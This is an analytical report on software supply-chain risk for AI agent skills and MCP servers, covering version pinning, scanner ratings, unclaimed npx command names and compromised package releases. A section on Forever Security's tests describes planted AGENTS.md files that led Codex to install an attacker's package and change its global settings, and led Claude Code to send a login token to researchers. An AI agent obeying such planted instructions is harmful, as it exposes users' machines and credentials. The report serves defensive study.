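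Most skills reach users through Git, and most formats use whatever is on the repository's default branch at download time. Few skill loaders accept a commit hash, and fewer store the hash of the commit they downloaded. Lockfiles, where they exist, typically record a name and a version but no digest of the files. If the repository's owner later changes the code behind that version, the loader has no digest to check the new files against.

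Some people copy the skill's folder into their project instead. This is a kind of pin, because the copied instructions stay the same until someone edits them. But Jia and colleagues cite a complaint from Claude Code users that such copies don't record the original repository, path or version. A user with a copy can't easily tell whether it matches a reviewed version, or whether the author has since fixed a fault in it. Names don't help much, since 58.73% of the skills in the study share their name with another skill. The researchers recommend that developers record the version and source repository of everything a skill reuses, as a lockfile does.

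### How scanners rate unpinned commands

The table compares five scanners and GitHub's advice for workflow authors. "Unknown" means that the answer is not clear from the published rule or any published result.

| | Name without a version | Exact version | Full commit hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snyk Agent Scan, finding W012 | Medium | Unknown | Unknown |
| Mondoo, rule for npx | Finding | No finding, judging by the rule's wording | Unknown |
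| mcprotect, rule SC-001 | Medium | No finding | Unknown |
| ClawHub's *Snyk Skill Scanner* (2026), a ClawScan audit | Pass, with a note | Recommended in the note | Unknown |
| OpenSSF Scorecard, Pinned-Dependencies check | Finding | Finding for a Python package | No finding for a GitHub action |
| GitHub's advice on actions | Advises against branches | Advises against version tags in most cases | Recommended |

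Mondoo's rule, the simplest, flags `npx <pkg>` "without a version pin" because npx then takes the latest release from npm when the command runs. By that wording, `npx some-tool@1.4.2` should pass. The rule does not mention Git addresses, so it is unclear whether Mondoo would treat `npx github:owner/some-tool` followed by a commit hash as pinned.

Mondoo reports the `-y` flag in find-skills as a separate problem because it skips the confirmation prompt. Deleting the flag would remove that finding but protect few agents, because agents rarely see the prompt.

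Snyk's W012, "Unverifiable external dependency detected", is broader. Snyk publishes the results on skills.sh, a public directory of skills, under the name of the audited skill. Four Snyk audits each gave a medium rating, with different scores. The skill in *security-scan* (2026) runs `npx ecc-agentshield` with no version and received a score of 1.00. The skill in *review-codex* (2026) uses bunx with the tag "latest", and the one in *codex-commit-review* (2026) runs a GitHub repository through npx without naming a commit. Both received 0.90. The skill in *github-actions-workflows* (2026) received 0.80 and uses GitHub actions at version tags such as `@v4` and, in one case, at the branch `@main`.

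The scores do not track how easily the code can change. npm normally resolves a bare name and the tag "latest" to the same release, yet one scored 1.00 and the other 0.90. According to Rubinlake's *Agent Scan Assess*, Snyk says Agent Scan combines fixed rules with language-model judges, which may explain some of the variation. W012 also does not mean that Snyk found harmful code, although its text includes the phrase "potentially malicious external URL". Invariant Labs' *issue code reference* lists a separate code, E006, for malicious patterns such as backdoors and data theft.

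W012 can apply even when a skill downloads nothing. The skill in Snyk's *codearts-issue* (2026) tells the agent to read a file in a neighbouring folder, `../codearts-shared/SKILL.md`, and Snyk rated this medium, with a score of 0.90. The concern is reasonable, because the file controls the agent and is not part of the audited skill, but it has little to do with whether a command pins a package version.

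Other scanners are more lenient about similar behaviour. In the ClawScan audit, ClawHub passed a skill that runs Snyk's scanner without specifying a version. It noted that the command may run a newer release than the one previously reviewed, and recommended pinning the version to users who care about reproducibility. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *performing-sca-dependency-scanning-with-snyk* (2026) rated a skill that helps install Snyk's command-line program "SAFE", and justified the download on the grounds that Snyk is a well-known security company. This justification relies on the publisher's reputation, so it would no longer hold if someone stole a publishing token, even though the skill's text would be unchanged.

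Two of the scanner makers recommend running their own tools with unpinned commands, which their scanners flag. mcprotect's advice on pinning ends with `npx mcprotect@latest`, and Snyk tells users to run `uvx snyk-agent-scan@latest`. One reason to run the latest version is that a scanner with old rules misses new attacks. But these commands also let whoever controls the scanner's package run new code on every machine where someone uses them.

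Scanning can itself run unpinned code. Snyk warns that Agent Scan executes the commands in an MCP configuration to start the servers and read their tool descriptions. If a command is `npx -y some-tool`, the scan may download and run the package the user was unsure about. Agent Scan asks before it starts each server, and Snyk recommends using a container or disposable machine to scan configurations from other people.

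### Whether a commit hash changes the rating

Of the scanners, OpenSSF Scorecard has the clearest rule on pinning. It rates open-source projects on a series of security checks, and its Pinned-Dependencies check counts a dependency as pinned only if a hash identifies it. Referring to a GitHub action by its full commit hash in a workflow removes the finding for that action and can raise the project's score on the check. However, Scorecard examines the files a project uses to build and release software, so it would not normally check the settings of a user's agent.

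GitHub recommends pinning actions to full commit hashes because an action's version is a Git tag, which its owner can move. So although a label such as `@v4.2.1` looks like an exact version, it offers much less protection than an exact version on npm.

Scorecard applies its strict standard to registry packages too. In a GitHub thread, one user reported that it had flagged a workflow for installing a Python package at an exact version without a hash. The user objected that pip, Python's package installer, had no option to include a hash in the command, and that a separate requirements file would add too much clutter. An npx user would face the same difficulty, since an npx command has no place for an integrity hash either.

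A maintainer agreed that Scorecard should handle the case better, but gave a different reason. The workflow could only read the repository and had no access to secrets, so a malicious package could have done little damage. The maintainer did not say that an exact version is as good as a hash.

The evidence suggests, but does not prove, that a commit hash makes little difference to Snyk's ratings. In all four audits of package runners and actions, Snyk's explanation is that the skill fetches external code, executes it and needs it to work. None of the audits mentions a missing version. The same explanation would apply to `npx ecc-agentshield@1.2.3`, or to a repository pinned to a full commit hash. A language-model judge might still give a pinned command a lower score. We can't tell from Agent Scan's public source code, because part of the analysis runs on Snyk's servers. Snyk could find out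 by auditing the same skill with and without the hash.

The closest published case, in Snyk's *deps* (2026), is a skill that helps users pin GitHub actions by looking up their commit hashes on GitHub. Snyk gave it a medium rating under another code, W011, because the agent reads public repository data that could contain planted instructions. A skill can therefore get a warning while doing what GitHub recommends, but this case doesn't show how Snyk rates a hash that is already in a command.

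An exact version should satisfy Mondoo and mcprotect, since both describe their rules in those terms. Replacing a registry package with a Git address and a full commit hash might pin the tool's code more firmly, but a scanner that only looks for a version number after an `@` might still flag the command.

### Code that can change and code that nobody has reviewed

A rating for an unpinned command can mix the question of whether the code can change after review with the separate question of whether anybody has reviewed it at all. A scanner can mostly determine from the command's text whether the code can change, but the text contains no information about whether anybody has reviewed it.

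Suppose a security team reviews and approves version 1.4.2 of a tool. If the agent's configuration contains only the tool's name, the agent may run 1.5.0 the following week, which the team hasn't approved. Pinning an exact version or a commit hash prevents this for the tool's own code. But if the team never reviewed 1.4.2, pinning it makes every machine run the same unreviewed code.

Reviews of MCP servers go out of date, so someone who approved a server by name can't assume the approval still applies. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) surveys MCP servers and compares what different versions of the same server advertise to an agent. About half of the servers with more than one version had changed what they advertised, and the study puts the share of silent changes at two in five. Another 370 servers had moved to a different host while keeping their name. Servers with silent changes had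 three times the odds of a high-severity finding. This is a correlation, and servers that change often may simply have more features and more faults.

There is also good evidence that people pin code without reviewing it. Li and colleagues compared the dependencies of ClawHub skills with a database of publicly known vulnerabilities. Of the 3,128 skills whose dependency versions they could determine, 49.6% used at least one version with a known vulnerability. The share was 50.7% when they counted only exact versions and lockfiles, so pinned dependencies were no safer on this measure.

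Of the 762 skills in which the author had pinned a vulnerable version, 435 (57.1%) had at least one vulnerability that was already public on the day the skill was published. Across all vulnerable dependencies, pinned or not, the vulnerabilities that were already public had been public for a median of 676 days, and a fixed release was available in 98.6% of these cases.

Of the 1,350 vulnerable exact versions in Python skills, 1,158 came from files that five authors had generated with `pip freeze`, a command that lists every package installed on a machine with its version. One such file, copied into 40 skills, accounted for 1,092 of them. Probably nobody chose the versions in these files, even though an exact version on every line looks careful. The count of vulnerable pins therefore reflects the practices of a few authors more than those of authors in general.

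Pinning also kept vulnerabilities in place. Six months later, 88.7% of the vulnerabilities that the researchers could check again were still there. Skill authors had upgraded or removed the affected dependency in only 1.7% of cases, even though 55% of the affected skills had a new release in that time.

Li and colleagues found that input from an agent could reach the vulnerable function in only 3.0% of the affected skills, so most of the outdated packages were a poor target for an attacker who controls only the text that the agent reads. A malicious release, however, needs no particular input, because its code can run as soon as the tool loads it.

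mcprotect's instructions for fixing a configuration show how easily the two questions run together. It tells users to ask npm for the package's current version and add that number to the command, and says that this pins them to a "known-good release". The procedure contains no step in which anyone finds out whether the release is good. If an attacker had published a hostile version that morning, a user following the instructions would pin the hostile version, and mcprotect's finding about unpinned packages would disappear.

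## Experiments with unclaimed package names and planted instructions

A pin fixes which release of a package a command runs, but the command also has to name the right package. Researchers have found commands in documentation, agent skills and project files that named packages nobody had registered. They registered some of those names, and machines downloaded the packages they published and, in some experiments, ran them. In separate tests in October 2026, OpenAI's coding agent Codex installed a package named in a planted instruction file in more than 90% of attempts. Adding a version number would not have prevented any of this, because the owner of a package name decides what each version contains.

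### How a command leads to a stranger's package

Many npm packages have a scope, a prefix such as `@vue/` that reserves a group of names for one owner. A command name cannot contain a slash, so a scoped package's command always differs from its full name. For example, the web framework Vue has a package called `@vue/cli-service` that provides the command `vue-cli-service`. On a machine without the package, `npx vue-cli-service` requests a registry package called `vue-cli-service`. That name is outside the `@vue/` scope, so anyone could register it.

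The longer command `npx --package=@vue/cli-service vue-cli-service` avoids the problem by naming both the package and the command. According to the readme of an older npx version, hosted by Socket, `--package` defaults to the command's name, and users need it when the package and command names differ. Documentation often gives only the short form because it works for anyone who has already installed the package.

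### From a rejected report to a $30,000 bounty

The idea grew out of dependency confusion, which the researcher Alex Birsan described in 2021. In that attack, an attacker publishes a public package with the same name as a company's internal one, and the company's machines install the public package by mistake. Companies paid Birsan more than $130,000 in rewards, according to Willison's *dependency confusion*. According to Node.js Security's *Vue CLI Security Fix to Mitigate NPM Binary Planting*, Birsan also experimented with the name vue-cli-service when the real package had about 600,000 downloads a week. A Vue maintainer then changed the documentation to `npx --no vue-cli-service`, which fails if the command is not installed.

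In August 2024 a developer with the username alxndrsn showed that a stranger could take over npx commands by registering packages under the same names. According to the security company SafeDep, npm rejected the report as "consistent with documented expectations". This fits the bug bounty rules in *npm Registry*, by npm's owner GitHub, which make users responsible for vetting the packages they install. GitHub also scans the registry for malware. In the reverse problem, a package declares a command with the same name as somebody else's tool. Socket reports in *npm bin script confusion* that GitHub said this was working as designed.

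alxndrsn has since registered vue-cli-service defensively. The description on npm's page for *vue-cli-service* reads "Squatting vue-cli-service and wrapping the binary so that others don't", and the page shows 97,430 downloads a week.

The firm Lupin & Holmes had found the same weakness in January 2024, before alxndrsn's report, but V.M. published the details only in May 2026. At a hacking event where companies pay for vulnerabilities, the team found a package.json file in a company's website code, with a script that ran an npx command whose name nobody had registered. The team registered the name and showed that it could run code, but the company closed the report as "informative" because it did not believe anyone would install such a package. Later packages from the team sent back harmless data, which convinced the company to pay $30,000. V.M. writes that the technique has since worked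 mainly against Fortune 500 and cryptocurrency companies, but names none of them, so outsiders cannot check this claim.

Roni Carta and Adnan Khan introduced the name "npx confusion" in a talk at the security conference DEF CON in August 2025. Richter confirms in *Insights from DEF CON 33* that they presented successful attacks of this kind. Unlike dependency confusion, the attack doesn't need a private package, only a command name that nobody has registered.

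### Aikido's 128 unclaimed names

Eriksen's *npx Confusion* reports the largest published field experiment. Eriksen, who works for Aikido, a company that sells security scanning, noticed the problem in July 2025, when a database library's documentation included instructions to run `npx mikro-orm-esm` but the package did not exist on npm.

Aikido keeps a full copy of the npm registry. Eriksen extracted the npx commands from every package.json and README in that copy, checked which names had no package, and searched GitHub for other files with the same commands. Aikido registered 14 of the missing names in July 2025 and another 114 in January 2026. npm refused a few others, such as `rsbuild` and `napi`, under a check meant for typing errors, which rejects names too similar to existing packages.

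Over seven months npm counted 121,539 downloads of these packages, or 3,903 a week on average. Three names accounted for 79% of them.

| Name that Aikido registered | Package that provides the real command | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| `openapi-generator-cli` | `@openapitools/openapi-generator-cli` | 48,356 |
| `cucumber-js` | `@cucumber/cucumber` | 32,110 |
| `depcruise` | `dependency-cruiser` | 15,637 |
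| 11 other names with published counts | Various | 12,058 |
| The remaining 114 names | Various | 13,378 |

The last row is the total minus the published counts, and it averages about 117 downloads per name. Eriksen says every new release gets 60 to 100 downloads from security scanners and mirrors (servers that copy the registry), so most of the 114 names may have had few or no real users.

Eriksen presents the rise as growing use, but the same effect may explain much of the busiest day, 16 January 2026, which had 4,236 downloads. Aikido published 114 new packages that month, which by Eriksen's estimate would cause roughly 7,000 to 11,000 scanner downloads. Scanners are a weaker explanation for the three most-downloaded names. `openapi-generator-cli` alone had 3,994 downloads in the last seven days of the count.

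Even downloads by real users don't measure how many times a package ran or how many victims it had. A build server that starts each job on a clean machine may fetch a package hundreds of times a week, so thousands of downloads can come from a handful of organisations. Some downloads may come from projects that list the name as a dependency and never run it. Downloads can also undercount executions, because npx keeps a copy of the package and can run it many times after one download.

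Eriksen reports download counts, which do not show whether the code ran. The article's estimate of "potentially ~4,000 compromised machines per week" assumes that each download went to a different machine and that an attack on it would have succeeded. V.M. later cites the same total as more than 121,000 "executions", although it counts only downloads.

The number of files that mention a name did not predict its downloads well. `styleguidist` appeared in 246 npm packages but had 805 downloads, and `git-scripts-pre-push` appeared in 126 packages but had 93 downloads, about what scanners alone would produce. Many of those mentions are probably scripts in projects that have the real tool installed, so npx never contacts the registry. `mikro-orm-esm` appeared in no npm packages but had 314 downloads.

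### A package name that a language model invented

Most of Aikido's names belonged to real commands. Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* describes one that did not, `react-codeshift`, which seems to combine the names of two real tools for rewriting code, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Eriksen traced it to a single commit of 17 October 2025 that added 47 LLM-written agent skills to a public repository. At least two of the skills contained an instruction to run `npx react-codeshift`.

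By the time Eriksen registered the name on 14 January 2026, 237 GitHub repositories contained it, none of them prominent. About 100 were forks that kept the file in its original place, and one user had copied it into more than 30 repositories. Somebody had translated the skill into Japanese, and somebody else had replaced npx with bunx but kept the invented name. All of these repositories repeated one mistake, so they are evidence of how people copy skills, not of how often models invent names.

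The package had about 74 downloads on its first day, which is normal for scanners, and then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 on the next five days. Eriksen attributes these 12 later downloads to agents following the skill, because an unused package normally drops to zero. That is plausible, but npm's counter does not distinguish agents from people who pasted the command or from late scanners. The case shows that an invented name can spread widely and get a few downloads, but not that any agent executed the package, which was empty.

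### Call-backs from company networks

Better evidence of execution comes from an experiment with llms.txt and llms-full.txt, files that websites publish to help AI systems read their content. Mugglehead's *Faulty website documentation could trick artificial intelligence agents into installing malware* names the researcher as Alon Hertz. According to Schneier's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026), the sample was 6,214 live domains of defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms, with 8,265 such files between them. On 120 sites, a file pointed to an unregistered package or internet domain.

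The researchers registered a handful of the names and published packages that contacted their server when run. A machine at a Fortune 500 company contacted the server within an hour, and "a few dozen more" followed, according to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*. The agents involved included Claude, Codex and Nous Research's Hermes.

A call-back means code ran, which cannot be established from a download count. But TechRadar does not report how the researchers recognised the agents, whether a person had approved the commands, or how many of the call-backs came from the same company. The 120 sites include some where only an internet domain was missing, so 120 is not the number of unclaimed packages.

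### 21 names taken from Google's packages

Anyone can find such names in the registry as well as in documentation, because the registry publishes the commands of every package. On 12 August 2026, somebody published 21 packages with names from Google's projects, according to SafeDep. For 18 of them, the publisher could have read the command names in registry metadata, removed any scope and checked which were free. The other three names probably came from source code that Google had never released on npm.

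Several names matter directly to agents, such as `code-assist-mcp`, the command for the MCP server package `@googlemaps/code-assist-mcp`. A user who leaves out the scope in an agent's configuration asks npx for a different package. Some of SafeDep's examples are unscoped packages, such as `koa-karma-proxy`, whose command is `karma-proxy`, even though SafeDep presents this as a gap in scoped packages.

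The publisher released two packages at 13:23 UTC and the other 19 between 16:57 and 16:59, then removed all 21 at 17:22, so most were available for less than half an hour. Their install scripts sent the machine's name, operating system, processor type and Node.js version to a server, but collected no passwords, keys or files. The publisher described the packages as part of authorised security research. SafeDep does not say who authorised the research or how many machines sent data.

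SafeDep thinks the publisher was targeting automated builds that run `npm install`, rather than people who type npx commands. The same packages could have affected both, because older versions of npm run install scripts for both commands. npm 12 blocks install scripts by default, so npx would probably have downloaded a package without sending any data. However, a hostile publisher would not need an install script.

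According to SafeDep, lockfiles do not protect command names. This is true when somebody runs npx outside the project, but inside a project installed from a correct lockfile, npx finds the real command and does not look for a stranger's package with the same name. SafeDep recommends that companies list the commands in their own packages and register placeholder packages under the unclaimed names.

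### Planted instructions and Forever Security's tests

In the cases so far, someone wrote the wrong name by mistake. Forever Security, a company that monitors AI agents, found a case in which an attacker had chosen the name deliberately. Its software stopped a customer's coding agent from installing `function-color`, a malicious npm package from a campaign that had gone unnoticed for about two years. The instruction to install it came from an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder. Developers normally use such a file to give an agent instructions for a project.

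According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, the location matters because a website can save a file there without the user's approval, and operating systems do not treat a text file as a program. Nobody knows how this file reached the customer's computer.

Forever published its tests on 22 October 2026, according to Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026). Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that the researchers replayed the customer's file unchanged in an isolated virtual machine. They opened Codex in the folder and gave it an ordinary task. Before starting it, Codex added a server to its own settings and installed the package named in the file. The settings apply to the whole computer, so later sessions in other folders also started the attacker's server.

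The researchers say this worked in more than 90% of attempts. In most attempts, they replaced the malicious package with a harmless program that opens a calculator, and they ran the malicious one only once. The substitution does not weaken the result much, since they were testing whether Codex would obey the file.

The 90% figure applies only when the file is already in place and the user has opened Codex in a folder that Codex trusts. The Downloads folder is trusted once the user has worked there. Neither Help Net Security nor Mynavi News gives the number of attempts or the model that Codex was using, so the figure's uncertainty is unknown. Forever also sells protection against such attacks.

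About half of Forever's customers run an agent in the Downloads folder at least sometimes, and about a quarter of agent sessions open a browser, which could visit a page that drops the file. These customers may not be typical, and Forever describes only one planted file from a real computer.

The researchers wrote a different file for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It redirected the agent's traffic to their server, which let them capture the user's login token, and did not install a package. Claude Code followed the file about half the time. Because the attacks differed, the two rates can't be used to compare the agents' willingness to install packages. Help Net Security reports that the researchers found Claude Code much harder to fool.

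### What pinning does when the name is wrong

Suppose that `@company/tool` provides the command `tool`, and nobody has registered a package called `tool`. An agent that wants version 1.4.2 might run one of these commands:

```
npx tool@1.4.2
npx --package=@company/tool@1.4.2 tool
```

Outside a project that has the tool, the first command fails until a stranger registers `tool`. The stranger can then publish a version 1.4.2, because that number is unused under this name. From then on, the command always runs that version of the stranger's code. A scanner that only checks for an exact version would accept this command. The second command selects the company's package.

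Choosing a suitable version number takes little effort. One of the 21 packages, `gaarf`, had version 3.2.1, while the real package had releases 3.2.0 and 3.3.0 with none in between. A request for `gaarf@^3.2.0` would have matched 3.2.1.

An integrity hash does not correct the name either, since a lockfile made from the wrong package holds the digest of the stranger's file.

Pinning the wrong package can still protect a user from later malicious releases if the current release is harmless, though the user won't have the intended tool. Checkmarx describes a package that developers install by mistyping a command. It has 2,760 dependent packages and so far only prints a greeting. Checkmarx considers projects that list the current version in package.json safe from a later malicious release. This is true if they list an exact version, but npm normally writes a range, which doesn't protect them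 without a lockfile.

A stranger cannot freely choose a commit hash the way they can choose a version number. If a model invents a full hash, no commit will match and the command fails, but a stranger can later publish a version number that a model invented. If a person copies the hash from the genuine repository but mistypes the owner's name, a stranger with that name can offer the same commit but cannot put different files under its hash. The hash gives no such protection if the person copied it from the stranger's repository, because it then pins the stranger's code.

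An attacker who plants an instruction in a file writes the whole command, so the attacker can specify their own package at an exact version or their own repository at a full commit hash. The agent will then install exactly the code the attacker intended.

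## What compromised releases show about pinning

Pinning can help when a correctly named package becomes malicious, but it cannot correct a wrong name. In the postmark-mcp, axios and Tensorlake SDK incidents, the attacker had to publish a new version number, so anything that stayed on an earlier version kept the earlier code. The axios attack could still reach people who had pinned a tool if that tool accepted any recent version of axios.

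In two attacks on GitHub Actions, attackers moved existing version tags to malicious code. Workflows that referenced those tags ran the malicious code, while workflows pinned to a full commit hash from before the attack still got the old code.

The table assumes that the user chose the version or hash before the attack. Most entries are inferred from how the tools resolve references, because incident reports rarely describe users who had pinned their packages.

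| Incident | No fixed version | Exact earlier version | Earlier hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp, September 2025 | Exposed | Not exposed | Not exposed with a lockfile |
| axios, March 2026 | Exposed on a new install | Not exposed if the pin was on axios; exposed on a new install if it was only on a tool that uses axios | Not exposed with a complete lockfile; exposed on a new install with only a tool's commit hash |
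| Tensorlake SDK, October 2026 | Exposed | Not exposed | Not exposed with a lockfile, or with a commit from before 7 October |
| tj-actions/changed-files, March 2025 | Exposed through any moved tag | Exposed, because the attacker moved version tags | Not exposed with a full commit hash |
| trivy-action, March 2026 | Exposed through any moved tag | Exposed for 76 of 77 version tags | Not exposed with a full commit hash |

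### postmark-mcp, a working server that turned hostile

postmark-mcp was an MCP server that let an agent send email through a service called Postmark. Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, reports that versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked as described. Version 1.0.16 added one line, which blind-copied every outgoing email to an address the package's developer controlled.

ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server* dates the hostile version to 17 September 2025, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates Koi's report to 25 September. The developer deleted the package after Koi contacted him, so the version was available for up to about eight days. Koi's scanning software flagged the change in behaviour between two releases. Koi says it did so as soon as 1.0.16 introduced the line, but people who didn't use the product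 had no warning until the report.

An agent application that ran `npx -y postmark-mcp` would have moved to 1.0.16 the next time it started. If it had specified `postmark-mcp@1.0.15`, it would have stayed on the version without the hostile line. A lockfile would have done the same, though its integrity hash would have added little because nobody altered the 1.0.15 file. But anyone who set up the server after 17 September and pinned the current version would have pinned one that contained the hostile line.

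Koi warns that deleting a package from npm does not remove it from machines that already have it. This is true of copies installed in a project or globally, and of servers that are already running. After the deletion, starting the server again through npx would probably have failed, even with the harmless version 1.0.15.

Postmark maintained its own MCP server on GitHub, and the developer copied that code and published it on npm under the same name. Someone who ran Postmark's repository at a reviewed commit would never have depended on this developer. Pinning would have helped, but so would checking who owned the npm package.

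### axios and the added dependency

axios is a JavaScript library for sending web requests, with more than 100 million npm downloads a week according to Trend Micro. On 31 March 2026 an attacker published two hostile releases, 1.14.1 and 0.30.4, within 39 minutes of each other. Solar Designer (2026), in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack*, quotes the maintainers' own account, in which the attacker took over the lead maintainer's PC through a deception that included a fake Slack workspace and a Microsoft Teams meeting. The maintainer had installed what looked like a missing Teams component, according to SOCRadar.

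Endor Labs compared axios 1.14.1 with 1.14.0 and found one changed line, which added the dependency `"plain-crypto-js": "^4.2.1"` to package.json. None of the 86 files in axios used that package. The attacker wanted only its install script, which npm ran automatically after resolving the dependency tree, according to Snyk. The attacker had published a harmless version 4.2.0 about 18 hours before the malicious 4.2.1, probably to give the package some history. Socket reports that 4.2.1 was published at 23:59:12 UTC on 30 March, minutes before the first compromised axios release.

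The security blog pipebreach and *Post Mortem*, a summary of the maintainer's account, both report that the two releases stayed on npm for about three hours. pipebreach credits the discovery to StepSecurity, whose software monitors network connections from build servers and detected some to an unfamiliar address.

SafeDep's *axios Compromised* warns that projects with the range `^1.14.0` or `^0.30.0` moved to the hostile releases on install. This applies to projects that had no lockfile or updated theirs during the three hours. A direct pin on axios 1.14.0 worked because the attacker had added a new dependency, plain-crypto-js, that was not in that release's package.json, rather than taking over a package that axios already used.

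However, few people run axios directly with a package runner. It is usually installed as a dependency of another package. During those three hours, running `npx some-tool@1.4.2` on a new machine would have installed axios 1.14.1 and plain-crypto-js if the tool accepted any recent version of axios. Pinning the tool to a commit hash would not have prevented this.

Staying on an old version of axios did not protect everyone either. Veracode's *Breaking Down the Axios Supply Chain Attack* identified other packages that distributed the same payload.

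### The Tensorlake SDK and a hostile main branch

Tensorlake is a cloud service that runs AI agents and the code they write in isolated environments. Developers use it through its SDK, an npm package named tensorlake. On 8 October 2026 an attacker released a malicious version of the package, 0.5.144. According to The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026), this version contained a preinstall script that launched a program designed to steal access keys, including those in the configuration files of MCP servers. The program could also use stolen npm tokens to publish malicious versions of the victim's packages.

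*Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026), a November summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives the often-repeated detection time of about 11 minutes, which does not appear in The Hacker News' account. Users remained at risk after detection until npm removed the release. Socket's *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026) appeared at 02:54 UTC on 8 October, and The Hacker News reported the same day that the version was gone. The release was therefore available for at least 11 minutes and less than a day.

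Mishcon de Reya reports that the package gets about 12,000 downloads a week. If downloads were evenly spread, there would be about 13 in any 11 minutes, including some of older versions and some by scanners. The script also needed a package manager that runs install scripts, which npm 12 does not do by default. Tensorlake's isolation did not protect the machines where the script ran, because developers install the SDK on their own computers and build servers.

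Pinning an earlier exact version or installing from an existing lockfile would have kept 0.5.144 out, but the safety of a commit pin depended on its date. StepSecurity found that the attacker pushed the first hostile commit to the project's main branch at 01:20 UTC on 7 October, under a maintainer's name, and that the project's release workflow published the npm version a day later. A commit from the week before would have been safe, but someone who pinned the newest commit later on 7 October would have pinned the attacker's files while the newest npm version was still clean.

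Going back to a safe version does not undo an infection. The malware writes settings files for Claude Code and VS Code into any repository it can reach, so that it runs again when somebody opens the project. If a developer commits those files, pinning the repository to a later commit hash will pin them too.

### When the repository and the registry disagree

Other attacks in 2026 show that Git is only sometimes the safer source. jscrambler, a tool used in software builds, had a malicious npm release, 8.14.0, on 11 July. Socket flagged it after six minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Compromised jscrambler 8.14.0 npm Release Drops Rust Infostealer During Install* (2026). StepSecurity and SafeDep found no matching commit or tag in the project's repository, so installing the newest code from GitHub that day would not have brought in the files added to the npm release.

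LiteLLM, a Python program that passes requests to many AI models, had a similar mismatch on 21 October. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, the GitHub source tag for version 1.107.0 was clean, but the released packages contained malware. The attacker had made the release workflow build from a lookalike repository, Berri-AI/litellm, instead of BerriAI/litellm.

In the attack on Injective Labs, a maker of cryptocurrency software, the hostile code was in the official repository, as with Tensorlake. The commits came from the account of a developer with a long record of contributions, according to The Hacker News' *Injective Labs GitHub Compromise Pushes Wallet-Key-Stealing npm Packages* (2026). The attacker then published new versions of 17 related packages that each pinned the exact hostile version of the SDK, which guaranteed that their users would get the malware.

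So installing from Git avoids an attack on the publishing step but not one on the repository. In the four cases, this difference didn't matter to people who stayed on an older release or commit, only to those choosing a new one.

### Redirected tags in GitHub Actions

GitHub Actions is a service that builds and tests code in automated workflows. An action is a reusable workflow step stored in a Git repository, and most workflows refer to actions by tag.

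tj-actions/changed-files is an action that lists the files a change affects, and more than 23,000 repositories used it. Between 14 and 15 March 2025, an attacker with a stolen token moved most of its version tags to one hostile commit. The commit printed the workflow's secrets, such as access keys, into the build log, which anyone can read if the repository is public. StepSecurity discovered the attack when its monitoring software reported an unexpected network connection.

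A workflow that named a version tag of the action, even an old one, ran the new code the next time it started. Workflows pinned to a full commit hash from before the attack kept running the old code because they did not look up the tag, unless a person or an update bot replaced the hash during the attack.

The same thing happened a year later to trivy-action, which runs the vulnerability scanner Trivy. On 19 March 2026 the attackers, a group called TeamPCP, redirected 76 of its 77 version tags, according to Akamai's *The Telnyx SDK on PyPI Compromise*. They used a token they had stolen three weeks earlier through a badly configured workflow. A build pipeline that used the remaining tag or an earlier commit hash would not have fetched the redirected code, so Akamai's claim that the attack infected any pipeline with Trivy in it is too broad.

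These two cases are the most direct evidence for commit hashes, because the hashes protected users where version labels did not. The damage also reached npm users who had never used the action. Likhith (2026), who works for StepSecurity, reports that the attackers stole npm tokens from pipelines that ran the compromised Trivy tools and used them to publish malicious patch versions of other packages. A patch version changes only the last part of the number, as from 1.4.2 to 1.4.3, and most version ranges accept it.

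### What carries over to package runners

A command such as `npx github:owner/some-tool#v1.4.2` has the same weakness that both attacks exploited, and so does a skill that an agent downloads from a default branch. Pinning to a full commit hash removes this weakness for package runners, as it does for actions.

Container images have movable tags too. In the October attack on LiteLLM, the tags `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable` pointed to the malicious image from 11:46 to 14:20 UTC, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). Choosing `main-stable` in the hope of a more cautious release gave no protection during that period.

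This lesson does not apply to `npx some-tool@1.4.2`. npm's public registry accepts each version number only once, so an attacker with a stolen publishing token cannot replace the contents of version 1.4.2 the way TeamPCP replaced the code behind Trivy's tags. None of the npm attacks above changed an existing version. The tj-actions compromise is therefore not a reason to replace every npm version number with a commit hash.

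A commit hash also fixes less code when a package runner uses it than when a GitHub workflow does. GitHub does not install npm dependencies for JavaScript actions, so authors normally commit a file that includes them. The hash then fixes the dependencies too. When npm installs a package from Git, it normally picks the dependency versions during installation, so the hash does not fix them.

An action pinned by hash can still download other code when it runs. According to Likhith, the attack on Trivy included a malicious release of the scanner itself, version 0.69.4. A workflow that pinned the action but let it download the newest scanner could have run that release.

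### An illustrative exposure calculation

The benefit of a pin depends on how often a machine would otherwise take the newest release, and on how long a hostile release lasts. This example is illustrative and does not measure any real group of users. A hostile release of a tool is live for three hours, and every start fetches the newest version. If the starts are evenly spaced, the chance that at least one of them runs the hostile release is:

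```
chance = hours the release is live / hours between starts   (at most 100%)
```

| When the user takes the newest version | Calculation | Chance of running the hostile release |
|---|---|---|
| At a start every 4 hours | 3 / 4 | 75% |
| At one start a day | 3 / 24 | 12.5% |
| At one pin update every 30 days | 3 / 720 | About 0.4% |

The calculation assumes that starts continue around the clock and that the attack begins at a random moment between two of them. It also assumes one attack, no release-age limit, and a person who updates the pin to the newest release without checking it. When starts are three hours apart or less, the chance is 100%.

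In practice, starts cluster in working hours, and attackers can choose when to publish. The compromised axios releases appeared soon after midnight UTC, so a laptop in Europe that was asleep until morning would have missed the three hours they were available, but a build server running through the night would have been exposed.

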